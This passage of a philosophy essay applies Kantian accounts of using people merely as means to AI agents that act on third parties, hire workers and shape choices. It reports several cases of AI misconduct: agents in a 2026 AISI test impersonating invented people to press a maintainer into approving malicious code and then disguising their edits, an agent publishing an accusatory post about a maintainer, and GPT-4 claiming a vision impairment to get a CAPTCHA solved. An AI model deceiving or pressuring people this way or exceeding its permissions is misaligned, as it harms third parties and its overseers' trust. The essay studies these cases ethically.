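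They also try to show that such a ranking is irrational. If someone asks me why I am crossing the room, I can say I want water, and if she asks why the water matters, I can say I need it to stay healthy. Each end gets its importance from a further one. They argue that the explanation can finish only with something valuable in itself, which is the capacity to choose ends for reasons. Other people have that capacity too, so my ends aren't more important than theirs just because they are mine. If I sacrifice someone's humanity for one of my ends, I therefore put the end above the thing that gives it value.

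This view gives grounds to condemn Meiwes even though Brandes agreed, because Meiwes put his own gratification above Brandes's life. It can also explain how people might use *themselves* merely as means, which is hard to do with consent tests.

But unless we add a separate condition about use, the view counts too many acts as treating someone merely as a means. A man who lets a woman drown because he doesn't want to get his shoes wet ranks his shoes above her humanity, although he isn't using her. It is also often unclear what ranking an action implies. The bystander who drops White through the trapdoor can say he is acting for the sake of humanity, since he is saving five people. His critics will reply that dignity can't be summed across people, so five aren't worth more than one. But if nobody's humanity outweighs anybody else's, he can say he hasn't ranked anything above White's. To show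 that he has, we would need to explain why killing her differs from failing to save the five, and the value of humanity doesn't explain this by itself.

### One person or a million

The bystander saves only five people, but Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers a case in which we could save a million people from dying in a nuclear fire by using one person without giving him any chance to refuse. On the possible consent test, we would be using him merely as a means. Kant's prohibition has no exceptions, so we would have to let the million die. Many people can't accept this. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Alexander Guerrero argued in 2016 that treating someone merely as a means is not always wrong.

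One way to defend this is to treat using someone merely as a means as a pro tanto wrong, which means there is always a strong reason against it, but saving a million lives can be a stronger reason for it. On this view, the man we used still has a complaint. If he survives, we owe him an apology and whatever compensation we can give him, and if he dies, we owe something to his family.

Defenders of this view have to say when other reasons are strong enough. Most people think saving five patients doesn't justify the surgeon in killing one, so the answer has to change somewhere between five and a million. Any exact number would be arbitrary, but this isn't a decisive objection, since no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else either. Defenders have a harder time explaining why the number of lives saved should justify the killing at a million if it can't at five.

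Treating the prohibition as pro tanto is less helpful in cases of self-defence. When the man attacked by two muggers shoves one into the other to escape, he doesn't seem to owe the mugger he shoved an apology. If he had used that mugger merely as a means but had a good enough excuse, he would presumably owe him something. It is more plausible that he didn't wrong the mugger at all, and an account of using people merely as means should imply this.

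The other accounts handle the case of the million differently. On Parfit's definition, someone who uses the one man with great reluctance, and would gladly have taken his place, doesn't treat him merely as a means, so she doesn't need an exception to the prohibition.

For Fahmy, whether the prohibition can be absolute depends on whether our duty not to kill the man still applies when a million lives are at stake. If it doesn't, killing him violates no duty and so doesn't use him merely as a means. The prohibition can then remain absolute, but only because the duty now contains the exception. If the duty still applies and we are justified in violating it, the prohibition is only pro tanto. We may save the million in either case, but we wrong the man we kill only in the second.

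## AI agents that act on third parties

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or booking tickets. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Anyone else affected by its actions is a third party, and the principal may never find out which third parties the agent dealt with. Philosophers devised the readings of Kant's prohibition for cases in which one human being uses another, so to apply them here we first have to know who, if anyone, is using the third party.

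### Whose use it is

Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a legal agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under his control. Her authority covers whatever she can reasonably take the task to require, even if he never mentioned it. If he allows her $100 to send a parcel and she spends $150, she may have to pay the difference herself. Software hasn't agreed to anything and can't pay, so Riedl and Desai warn against treating it as equivalent to a human agent. If a secretary lies to a supplier on her employer's orders, she and her employer both use the supplier. If a program sends the lie instead, the employer still uses the supplier, but it is less clear that the program does too.

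Even patient-focused tests, which concern the situation of the person used, apply only when something plans the use, though not necessarily something we can blame. A lying message deceives the woman who reads it, whether a person or a program composed it. But the prohibition applies only if somebody uses her, and both Kerstein's and Kleingeld's definitions of use refer to an agent's intentions or reasoning.

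Agent-focused tests also need a maxim. *Maxims*, an article on Kant's use of the term, argues that a maxim must specify both what is done and the end it is done for. Otherwise Kant's self-interested shopkeeper would have the same maxim as a fair-minded one.

Sometimes the maxim is plainly the principal's. If a man tells his agent to write to fifty strangers and pretend to be a charity, the program is his tool. But principals usually ask for a result and leave the method to the agent. Suppose he asks for a cheap hotel room, and the agent gets a discount by telling the receptionist that he works for the hotel chain. He never thought about the receptionist, so by Kleingeld's test he doesn't use her. But he would if he had reason to expect this kind of deception and didn't care, like someone who hires a debt collector and says he would rather not know the details. His maxim would then be to get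 the room through whoever can be made to help, whether or not they consent.

Maxims are general, so a developer can have a policy that covers people it will never meet, including the receptionist, even though it is less directly involved than the principal. A company that trains an agent to get results, knowing that the agent will often need other people's help, has to decide whether those people's agreement matters.

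We might also attribute a maxim to the system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording goals, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The plans determine how the agent acts, and the agent can revise them as things happen. A plan to get the staff rate by claiming to work for the hotel chain specifies an act and an end, and we can cite that plan to explain the agent's message to the receptionist.

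Many Kantians would object to calling this a maxim. *Maxims* connects maxims with actions that we impute to responsible agents. León holds in *Kant and the Question of Moral Judgment* that what machines do is amoral because human programmers set their ends. Jo argues in *Can AI Will?* that a moral agent must be able to ascribe desires to itself, and that being clever is not enough.

Sanwoolu (2025) thinks that Kantian principles can constrain AI systems even though they aren't moral agents. Sanwoolu is answering writers such as Talbot and colleagues, who conclude that deontological standards can't apply to AI because it lacks moral agency. A child who always tells the truth because her parents forbid lying follows a principle she doesn't yet understand. Similarly, a system could simulate acting on maxims and testing them, without anybody holding it morally accountable.

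This modest position is enough for the mere-means prohibition, because we don't need to know whether a planner has free will to find out whether its plan made someone serve an end regardless of her agreement. We do need to find the plan that actually guided the action, and a system's own account of its maxim may not help much. Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini for the maxim of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was that Harry is willing to waste energy and that he acts wrongly. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini answered that he can't afford a better oven, and had more difficulty judging that maxim. Both maxims fit what Harry did. An agent's records from before it acted, and its behavior when somebody got in its way, are better evidence of its plan than an explanation it composes afterwards.

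Most recent Kantian work on AI concerns other questions. Sanwoolu relies on the Formula of Universal Law, partly because the other formulas have requirements about rationality and the will that machines can't meet. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for the same formula. Sanwoolu expects all the formulas to give the same results. But even if they forbid the same actions, the Formula of Universal Law doesn't identify which of those actions use someone merely as a means.

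*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) turned the Formula of Humanity into a computer program, using models of cause and effect to represent means and ends. It was meant to contribute to machine ethics rather than to interpret Kant correctly. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Sticker applies the prohibition on mere use to language models, mainly out of concern for workers. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, defend their earlier focus on the duty to cultivate one's own humanity. That exchange is about people's use of AI, not what an AI agent may do to a stranger.

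### A consent rule that a developer installs

A developer could train an agent not to use people without their consent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes such a rule in a "constitution", a written set of principles, for what it calls a deontological agent. One article forbids using anyone merely as a means "to advance others' welfare" and makes each individual's body, labor and agency "inviolable without consent". The first clause would forbid a surgeon from killing one patient to save five. Taken literally, it doesn't cover using people just to finish a task, which an AI agent is more likely to do, so the second clause has to cover most cases.

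Kleingeld holds that an agent must also respect consent "as a matter of moral principle". A developer could install a consent rule just to avoid lawsuits, as the dictator might use only volunteers to save herself trouble. If the maxim that matters is the developer's, meeting Kleingeld's requirement depends on why the developer installed the rule. Similarly, a hospital's consent form has no principles, but a researcher can use it because she respects her subjects or because the hospital's lawyers insist.

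If the maxim belongs to the AI system, the requirement is harder to meet. Kleingeld ties the principle to valuing rational beings as ends in themselves, and few people would say a program values them that way just because it asks before acting. On a strict reading, an agent with its own maxim would then use everyone merely as a means, however carefully it sought their consent. The outward action may still be permissible, as it is when the gangster pays for his coffee.

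Third parties need an agent's outward actions to be reliably right. Kleingeld gives reliability as a reason for acting on moral maxims, since someone who acts well only when it suits him will sooner or later act badly. We can test an agent's reliability without settling what it values, by checking whether it still asks for consent when a refusal would make it fail at its task or when its principal is in a hurry. If the agent drops the rule under such pressure, the rule is like the dictator's preference for volunteers, but if the agent keeps it, people get most of the protection that a principle would give them.

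A developer's rule doesn't fully protect third parties, because the developer can remove it. Kleingeld connects the prohibition on using persons merely as means with freedom from other people's discretion, and someone protected only by a company's current settings is still subject to the company's discretion. A law requiring the rule would protect her more, whatever the company's motives.

### Fake identities and an open-source maintainer

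In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted on people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

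In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which accepts changes from outsiders if a maintainer approves them. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

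AISI neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbade it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But this doesn't fully explain its conduct, because it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

AISI's plan did not involve the maintainer. AISI wanted to compare two testing environments, and it allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. By Kleingeld's test, then, AISI didn't use him. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, but this is a failure of care, like that of the mine owner who doesn't check where his runoff goes. The developers were even less directly involved. If only human beings can use people, nobody used the maintainer, which is hard to accept when so much effort went into getting him to approve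 the code. The agent's plan, however, relied on his approval to get the code accepted. That is a good reason to say that the agent used him, whether or not we can blame the agent.

Under Kerstein's definition, the agent used him even though he refused, because it did something to him intending his participation to serve its end. The verdicts that follow are inferences from definitions that were written about people.

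On the bare actual consent reading, the agent used the reviewer merely as a means, because he had agreed to review proposals from contributors, not to take part in a test. The same is true on Kleingeld's account if the agent has a maxim, because an agent that responds to a challenge by thinking about a new identity hasn't made its plan conditional on anyone's consent.

The possible consent test is harder to apply, because the maintainer could refuse the code and did. But like Kant's lender, he couldn't refuse the real plan, because he didn't know about it. He thought several people wanted the change, but a single program was behind them all. The idea of continuing under a new identity also counts against the agent on O'Neill's version, because it suggests that the agent, like the landlord with his Saturday viewing, would carry on after a refusal.

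Parfit's principle condemns the attempt too. If the maintainer could have decided what the agent did, he would have had decisive reasons to stop it, since malicious code could harm everyone who relies on the project and the benefit was a solved exercise. Suppose instead that AISI had sent him harmless code under false names to see whether maintainers notice such tricks, and had told him immediately afterwards. Parfit's principle would allow this if he had sufficient reasons to agree to it, which he might have had. Kleingeld would still want AISI to ask first. This wouldn't spoil the exercise, because a maintainer can agree in January to a drill on some unannounced day before June.

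The shared-ends test depends on the agent's proximate end, which was to get the malicious code approved. The maintainer couldn't share that end without giving up his aim of keeping the project safe, and he showed no sign of giving it up. It doesn't matter whether he could share the agent's ultimate end of solving the challenge. On Kerstein's hybrid account, the agent therefore used him merely as a means if it had no good reason to think that he could consent or share its proximate end.

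That proviso is a problem because AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it resembles the woman at the festival who sits on a man she believes to be a bag. Its reasoning then didn't involve using a person. Kleingeld doesn't excuse false beliefs that are the agent's own fault, and a human tester would be at fault if he never checked whether the people he was lying to existed. It isn't clear what it would mean for a program to be at fault in this way. The people who could have limited its access are easier to hold responsible, but for carelessness, not for using the maintainer. It is then hard to explain, on an agent-focused account, the maintainer's complaint that something lied to him to get what it wanted.

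Fahmy's account, on which using someone merely as a means requires violating a duty to him, has a different problem. The maintainer is clearly owed a relevant duty, and it is consent-sensitive, since he could agree to a drill. But if software can't owe duties, the agent used him without violating one, while AISI may have violated a duty of care without using him, so neither fits the definition. The natural repair is to hold whoever sets an agent to work responsible for its dealings with other people as if they were her own. Fahmy's definition could then apply to AISI, though AISI never intended the maintainer to play any part.

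Accounts based on attitudes are less useful here. Under Parfit's definition, mere use depends on whether the user regards someone as a tool, and nobody knows how to establish that about a program. We can study how far an agent would go to reach its goal, but that is only part of what Parfit means.

### A post about a named person

Willison (2026) describes a milder incident from February 2026. An account that appeared to belong to an autonomous AI agent proposed a minor improvement to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* says that the agent "allegedly" published the post, and records Shambaugh's report that the agent had researched him.

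Whether the agent used Shambaugh depends on what the post was for. If the post was meant to make him reopen the proposal, the agent used him by acting on his concern for his reputation. If the agent thought his decision was final and was only reacting to it, he no longer served any purpose for the agent, though the post might still have wronged him in the way an insult does. If a human operator told the agent to write the post, we should ask about the operator's purpose instead.

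If the post was meant as pressure, an actual consent reading seems to condemn it, because Shambaugh hadn't agreed to it. But people publish criticism of others without permission all the time, often to change their minds, and a rule against this would protect officials and companies from criticism by anyone they had treated badly. The possible consent reading is more lenient. Unlike the maintainer in the AISI case, Shambaugh knew what the agent was trying to get him to do and could keep refusing, unless the post was so damaging that he had no real choice. The hybrid account is lenient for the same reason, even if he couldn't share the end of getting the change accepted.

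Neither verdict depends on whether the accusation was fair, which is what most people would want to know. Fairness does matter under Parfit's principle, because someone has much stronger reasons to reject a false accusation than a deserved one. It also matters under Fahmy's account, if we owe it to people not to spread unfair charges against them. Here an account that begins with duties explains more than one that begins with consent, because critics have to be fair even though they don't need consent.

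### Moving a colleague's meeting

Most dealings between agents and third parties are routine. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a colleague to the following week. The assistant looks at her shared calendar, finds a gap on Tuesday, and writes to ask whether that time suits her.

If learning facts about a person in order to plan around her counts as using her, the assistant uses her when it reads her calendar. She shared the calendar to let people find times to meet, so her consent covers looking for a gap. But Kleingeld requires consent to the particular way a person is used. If the assistant notices an interview at a rival firm and tells the man that she may be leaving, it does something she never agreed to, even though she made the entry visible.

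The message is harmless on every reading if it is honest, since she can turn down Tuesday. It may be less harmless if the assistant signs it with the man's name. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, lists identity disclosure among its criteria for transparency and non-deception. If she only replies that Tuesday is fine, it hardly matters who wrote to her. But she might explain that she would rather wait because her marriage is breaking up. She would tell a friend this but not his software, and agreeing to a new date doesn't mean she consents to telling the software.

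The three consent readings differ on whether an AI assistant treats someone merely as a means when it acts without asking the person affected. Suppose an assistant with permission to edit a shared calendar moves a meeting to Tuesday. To make room, it shifts another person's appointment with a supplier to Wednesday, and she gets a notification.

If an assistant moves a colleague's appointment with a supplier without her agreement, it uses her merely as a means on an actual consent reading, unless she has accepted an office practice of moving one another's appointments. The possible consent test depends on what happens if she objects. She has a real chance to refuse if one click restores everything, but that chance comes too late if the supplier has already given away the old slot. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that ask for approval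 only after making a payment or changing a record.

On Parfit's principle, the assistant does nothing wrong if the new times suit her just as well, because she then has sufficient reasons to agree. The hybrid account probably allows it too, because she also wants the meeting to take place and can share the end of fitting it in on Tuesday unless this defeats a plan she wouldn't give up. On Fahmy's account, the answer depends on whether colleagues owe it to each other to leave their appointments alone, which may differ between offices.

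Consent releases people only from duties they owe to the person consenting. The man can therefore let the assistant rearrange his own week, but his instruction doesn't authorise it to change hers. Shi and DiFranzo apply this to the design of agents, arguing that permissions should name the people they cover as well as the files and accounts. They point out that access to a shared calendar isn't authority to cancel someone else's meeting. If the man is her manager and her contract lets managers set her hours, the assistant may be entitled to move her appointments, because she agreed to those terms when she took the job.

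In practice, third parties seem to have few ways to object. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge what an agent had done. These figures cover only public material, and some companies may have complaint procedures they don't describe publicly.

The standards developers train models to meet also tend to focus on the user. Riedl and Desai report that companies have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their summary, honesty includes not misleading the user, and harmlessness includes not being offensive and not carrying out dangerous tasks. If the assistant falsely tells the colleague that a client can only manage Tuesday, it hasn't misled its user, and the lie is neither offensive nor dangerous. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers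 to include disclosure to third parties in their definitions of honesty and harmlessness.

They also want agents to be loyal, as the law requires human agents to be, acting for the principal's benefit and not their own. Loyalty protects the man against an assistant that steers him towards its maker's business partners. It doesn't protect his colleague and may make things worse for her, since a perfectly loyal assistant would press for Tuesday however inconvenient she found it.

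*EEFA* makes a similar division. It measures respect for autonomy by how well an agent preserves the *user's* control, for instance by seeking confirmation, and deals with outsiders mainly under harm and deception. An assistant that checked with the man before moving his colleague's appointments would do well on autonomy even if it never asked her. The constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* is broader because it requires consent from "each individual", whether or not they are giving the instructions.

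### Predicting agreement instead of asking

An assistant that has read years of office email may be able to predict what the colleague would say. If it is right 98 times out of 100, the man could reasonably wonder why it should bother her with the question.

The assistant has evidence of hypothetical consent. On an actual consent reading this isn't enough, however good the evidence, just as it wasn't enough for the man who took his neighbour's ladder. The assistant also differs from Immanuela, the deceived researcher, because she believed that her subject *had* consented, while the assistant believes only that the colleague would.

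Asking her lets her make up her mind, rather than just report an answer she already has. She might say yes on condition that the meeting is short, or decide that she is tired of fitting in with everyone and say no for once. If the assistant acts on its prediction, she loses these options in all 100 cases, including the 98 it gets right. Whoever runs the predictor then controls her week, which is the kind of dependence that Kleingeld thinks the prohibition is meant to rule out.

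Asking also has drawbacks. Shi and DiFranzo warn that users who must constantly approve an agent's steps get tired and start agreeing out of habit. The same could happen to third parties once every colleague has an assistant that sends polite requests. Predicting a colleague's answer could help the assistant decide when to ask. If she would very probably refuse, it can look for another time without asking her. If she would very probably agree and the change is easy to undo, it could make a provisional booking and give her time to object. That satisfies the possible consent test, though Kleingeld would presumably want her to have accepted the practice first.

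Other readings give predictions a larger role. Under Parfit's principle, she must have sufficient reasons to agree, and the fact that she would agree is some evidence that she does. Kerstein's hybrid account relies on predictions more, because whether she can share the assistant's end depends partly on what she would be willing to give up. A good predictor can therefore make it reasonable to believe that she can share it. Under these readings, an agent with a better predictor may do more to people without asking them, which seems a serious drawback now that software can collect so much evidence about what people will put up with.

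Predicting a person's choice is easier to defend when nobody can ask them. Medical ethicists have discussed "patient preference predictors", programs that would estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. Since she can't answer, the alternative is a guess by her relatives or doctors, or a general presumption about what patients want. If a program is more accurate than these, relying on it respects her wishes more.

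Even so, the source of the estimate matters. Suppose the passer-by in the park learns from a program that 55 per cent of women with the jogger's age and medical history would refuse resuscitation. He should keep trying to revive her, because the figure is about other women, and Kleingeld's presumption that the jogger wants to live rests on moral grounds, not on a survey. The case would be different if the program had found a message in which the jogger told her doctor, after long thought, that she never wanted anyone to revive her.

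## AI agents that delegate tasks to people

Some AI agents pay people to carry out tasks, such as photographing a shop or collecting a parcel. There is little doubt that someone is using these workers, whereas an assistant that moves a colleague's appointment hardly needs her to do anything. Kerstein's and Kleingeld's definitions both count hiring a worker as use, because the plan relies on her labour to reach an end that she did not set. As with the open-source maintainer, it can be unclear whether the agent or the people behind it are using the worker.

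Hiring someone isn't wrong in itself. Kant's mason is a hired worker, and he uses his customer to get money. If the software agents are not persons, nobody wrongs them by using them merely as means, and they can't give or refuse consent on anyone's behalf. The arrangement should be judged by how it treats the people who do the work, and that depends a good deal on what they know about it.

### What the worker has to know

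Kant describes a contract as a "united will", and Kleingeld concludes that both sides must share an understanding of what they are agreeing to, including the end the worker will serve and what the job will require of her.

A job may require more than its title suggests. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 job listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, a website that opened that February for AI agents to hire people. Of these listings, 241 required workers to prove their identity, and 151 required them to work, be available or send evidence on more than one occasion. Someone who agrees to photograph a shop for $20 without knowing that the client also wants a copy of her passport hasn't agreed to the whole job.

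It is less clear how much the worker has to know about the task's purpose. A mason can build a house without knowing why his customer wants it, and few people could hire anyone if workers had to know every client's ultimate end. A reasonable limit is that the client must tell her whatever might lead her to refuse. The client has to predict what that is, and hypothetical consent also requires a prediction about her, but here the prediction only determines what to tell her, and she still decides whether to consent.

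O'Neill's test forbids plans that depend on the worker's ignorance. If a client leaves out the purpose because it is dull, the worker can still ask about it and turn the job down, but she can't if the client hides it because she would refuse. Parfit's principle doesn't require anyone to tell her the purpose, as long as she would have sufficient reasons to agree if she knew the facts. Kerstein's shared-ends test doesn't require it either, if she can share the client's proximate end. On Fahmy's account, whether she must be told depends on what clients owe workers, which surely includes the truth about the pay.

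The worker may also need to know who is hiring her. A united will requires two parties, and if software has no will, the second party must be a person or company behind the agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so contract and labour law don't provide for one that hires people. If she knows only the agent, she may have nobody to turn to if she isn't paid.

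### The CAPTCHA test

For many jobs, it hardly matters whether the client is a machine. A baker can fill an order for forty rolls without knowing what placed it. Whether the client was a machine mattered more in a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 that became widely known in 2023. ARC Evals ran the test, and its account, *The TaskRabbit example*, includes most of the transcript.

The researchers gave the model a false name, Mary Brown, and told it to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. A researcher did the typing and clicking for it. The model offered $20 on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and a worker opened the account. Logging in required solving another CAPTCHA, and a researcher replaced the model's reasoning with a hint that the worker could help. He solved one puzzle, but the login page showed another.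 Before the model sent him the second puzzle, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot.

The model's reasoning at this point begins, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It told the worker that it had a vision impairment and sent him the second puzzle, which he solved too. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the run. The researchers had supplied the false name and the hint, but the model made up the vision impairment.

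The model told the worker that he was helping someone who couldn't see well, when he was helping a program past a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep programs out. On an actual consent reading, he did not genuinely agree to solve the second puzzle for a machine. On O'Neill's possible consent reading, he had no chance to refuse the real plan.

Parfit's principle may be more lenient, because the puzzle took the worker a few minutes and he had some reason to help researchers find out what such models could do. Kerstein's hybrid account is lenient too if the worker could share the proximate end of getting the puzzle solved. He probably could, unless he had some end that he wouldn't have given up, such as keeping robots off websites. But the lie seems objectionable even if he would happily have helped a program. Fahmy could explain this by saying that we owe an honest answer to someone who sincerely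 asks whom he is working for.

### Software that hires people

AI agents can now hire people without a researcher operating the browser for them. RentAHuman lets programs post jobs directly. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites clients to let an AI agent choose the worker. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found a median pay of $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the listings came through channels meant for software, though people can use them too.

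Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent had posted a listing. Of the 303 listings, 300 were labeled "human", and Mehta and Deshkumar count all 99 from the software channels among them. In YeckehZaare's later sample of 779 listings, 676 were labeled as human, 72 as agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Nothing in the public data confirms these labels, and the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names.

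A human client can also be mistaken for an AI. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," but an artist had offered the job to try out the website. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Someone else earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, although the listing gave no reason for the task.

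Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run real businesses, has an agent called Luna managing a shop in San Francisco. SFist (2026) reports that one of the shop's employees said he had asked Luna whether he would speak to a human during the interviews, and Luna said no. He therefore knew before he took the job that an AI was interviewing him. But according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI, and it offered some applicants work after one call of five to 15 minutes. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they at least have an employer who can owe them wages.

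### Twenty small jobs

Suppose a company asks its agent for pictures of every street in a neighbourhood. The agent posts twenty jobs at $15 each, one street per job, and hires a different local person for each. It divides the work this way so that none of them can see what the pictures are for. No single listing looks suspicious. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that filters for harmful tasks must consider how innocent-looking steps combine. That is difficult for anyone who sees only one listing.

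If the company is a bakery chain that wants to hide its choice of a new site from rivals, the workers have little to complain about. They know what they have to do, they get paid, and they would have taken the job even if they had known its purpose. Parfit's principle allows this, as do the shared-ends tests. O'Neill's test probably does too, since the plan doesn't depend on preventing anyone from refusing. Kleingeld's account is harder to satisfy because, read strictly, it requires each worker to know the end she serves, and none of them does. If she needs to know only what might lead her to refuse, her consent is genuine, but the agent must still be prepared, as a matter of principle, to do without anyone who won't work for an unknown purpose.

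Now suppose the company buys old buildings and evicts the tenants, and it wants the pictures to help it choose which ones to buy next. The workers would refuse if they knew, so the agent hides the purpose from them. The listings and the workers' replies are the same as in the bakery case. If consent means only agreeing to take the picture, an actual consent reading can't distinguish the two projects. It can if consent requires knowing about a purpose that one would reject. Kleingeld and O'Neill can both object that the agent now divides the work to avoid refusals.

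Parfit's principle also rules out the eviction project, at least for a worker who might lose her own flat over a $15 job. But the verdict depends on whether she has sufficient reasons to consent, not on whether she would refuse. If another worker would turn down the bakery only because she can't stand its advertisements, she still has sufficient reasons to take the money, so the principle allows the agent to hide the client from her. On the actual and possible consent readings, hiding the client to avoid her refusal uses her merely as a means, even if her objection is silly.

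The shared-ends test does badly here because it considers proximate ends. The agent wants a picture of one street from each worker. A worker can share that end even if she is trying to keep her neighbours in their homes, since one picture is unlikely to get anyone evicted. The hybrid account then doesn't condemn the project, because it would do so only if the worker were unable to share the end. An agent could make almost any project pass these tests by dividing it into small enough tasks. Kerstein could reply that the agent uses the twenty workers together to get the whole survey, an end that does conflict with theirs. That description seems right, since it shouldn't matter whether the agent hires twenty people or one.

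On Fahmy's account, the company treated the workers merely as means only if it violated a duty to them. It is easy to accept a duty not to trick people into helping with their own eviction, but a general duty to explain what every job is for is much less plausible. Her account can therefore distinguish the eviction case from the bakery case.

In a third version, the agent tells the workers that the purpose is confidential, and they accept, knowing that it is withholding something. Couriers make similar agreements when they carry sealed envelopes. The workers' agreement is best understood as covering any purpose they could reasonably expect "confidential" to include, although Kleingeld's requirement that people know the end they serve would rule it out if taken strictly. It covers the bakery's plans but hardly a plan to empty the workers' own buildings. It doesn't cover fraud either, because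 Kleingeld thinks nobody should agree to help with a deception.

O'Neill's test gives a similar result, because the workers have a real chance to refuse a job with an unknown purpose but not to refuse the evictions. The confidentiality notice does not affect whether they can share the end of taking a picture. It makes little difference on Parfit's principle, since the evictions give them the same reasons to refuse. On Fahmy's account, accepting the notice may release the company from a duty to explain the job, but probably not from the duty not to trick people into work that threatens their own homes.

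The company could get applicants' agreement to more of what the work involves by telling them more about it, for instance that it concerns local property and that some residents may object. It would lose some applicants by doing so.

*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of online workers who may see harmful content, found that task designers worry that detailed warnings will put workers off, while workers want clarity and control. On a consent reading, if a warning would put workers off, that is a reason to give it.

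### When agents hire through other agents

One agent may plan a project while another contacts people. Fortune (2026) describes businesses in which a lead agent has sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven listings that apparently came from an AI assistant inside a code editor. The assistant may have passed software work to people without the programmer's knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that such chains of delegation diffuse responsibility.

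Suppose the property company's agent asks a second agent for pictures of twenty streets, and the second asks a third to find photographers. Each passes on only what the next one needs, so the third has no information about the evictions. If a photographer asks what the pictures are for, the third agent may truthfully answer that it doesn't know, or it may offer a plausible guess, such as a guidebook for tourists. She can end up with a false belief about the purpose even though no agent in the chain planned to deceive her.

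Information also gets lost on the way back. Another worker might agree on the condition that nobody uses her picture against the tenants. The third agent marks the job done and returns the file without her condition, so the first agent has no sign that she set one. If people had passed the work along, one of them might have become suspicious and refused to continue. Since the agents in the middle aren't persons, their acceptance of a task can't replace her consent.

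A company whose workers can't reach anyone who knows the purpose of their tasks is like the man who hires a debt collector and would rather not know the details. The company might compare itself to Immanuela, the researcher whom a subject's twin deceived, but she had taken proper care.

On Kleingeld's account, the first agent should therefore pass on anything about the purpose that might lead a worker to refuse, and require the other agents to report what each worker agreed to. It should leave out any picture that arrives without such agreement. O'Neill's test also requires that refusals have an effect. If a worker learns about the evictions halfway through and withdraws, her message has to reach an agent that can stop her picture from being used.

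Parfit's principle makes the information passed back up the chain more important. The first agent can't judge whether the workers have sufficient reasons to agree unless it learns facts such as that some of them live in the buildings. The hybrid account also depends on what it is reasonable to believe about the workers' ends, and an agent that receives only pictures has little basis for such beliefs.

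If software can't owe duties, on Fahmy's account the duties to the workers belong to the company. The company keeps those duties even if it puts three programs between itself and a photographer. If it owes her an honest answer about the evictions, it has to make sure she can get one from whichever agent hires her.

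## AI agents that shape people's options

The photographers in the last example work on somebody else's project. People also ask AI agents for help with their own decisions, and the agent then chooses which options to show them, in what order, and how to describe them. This lets it influence what they decide without giving them a task or deciding for them.

Writers on public policy call the setting in which people make choices "choice architecture". A nudge is a feature of that setting designed to influence people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of putting fruit and vegetables at eye level in a supermarket.

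Someone who arranges options doesn't always use the people who choose among them. Suppose a developer sorts flights by departure time, knowing that some travellers will take whatever comes first. This helps sell the early flights, but her plan doesn't depend on anyone buying them, so by both Kerstein's and Kleingeld's definitions she isn't using travellers to sell seats. If she instead sorts flights by how much commission each airline pays, her plan does depend on travellers buying the top ones, so she is using them.

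In a passage that *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) discusses, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that choice architecture and nudges are inevitable, so it is pointless to wish them away. Every list, for example, has to have some order. He thinks such points answer general objections to nudging, though he accepts that some nudges are unacceptable and that officials owe citizens transparency. But even though some flight has to come first on the developer's list, she can avoid choosing it for the commission. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* holds that AI makes the worries about nudges more serious. One reason to agree is that a supermarket arranges its shelves the same way for everybody, while an AI assistant can arrange the options differently for each customer.

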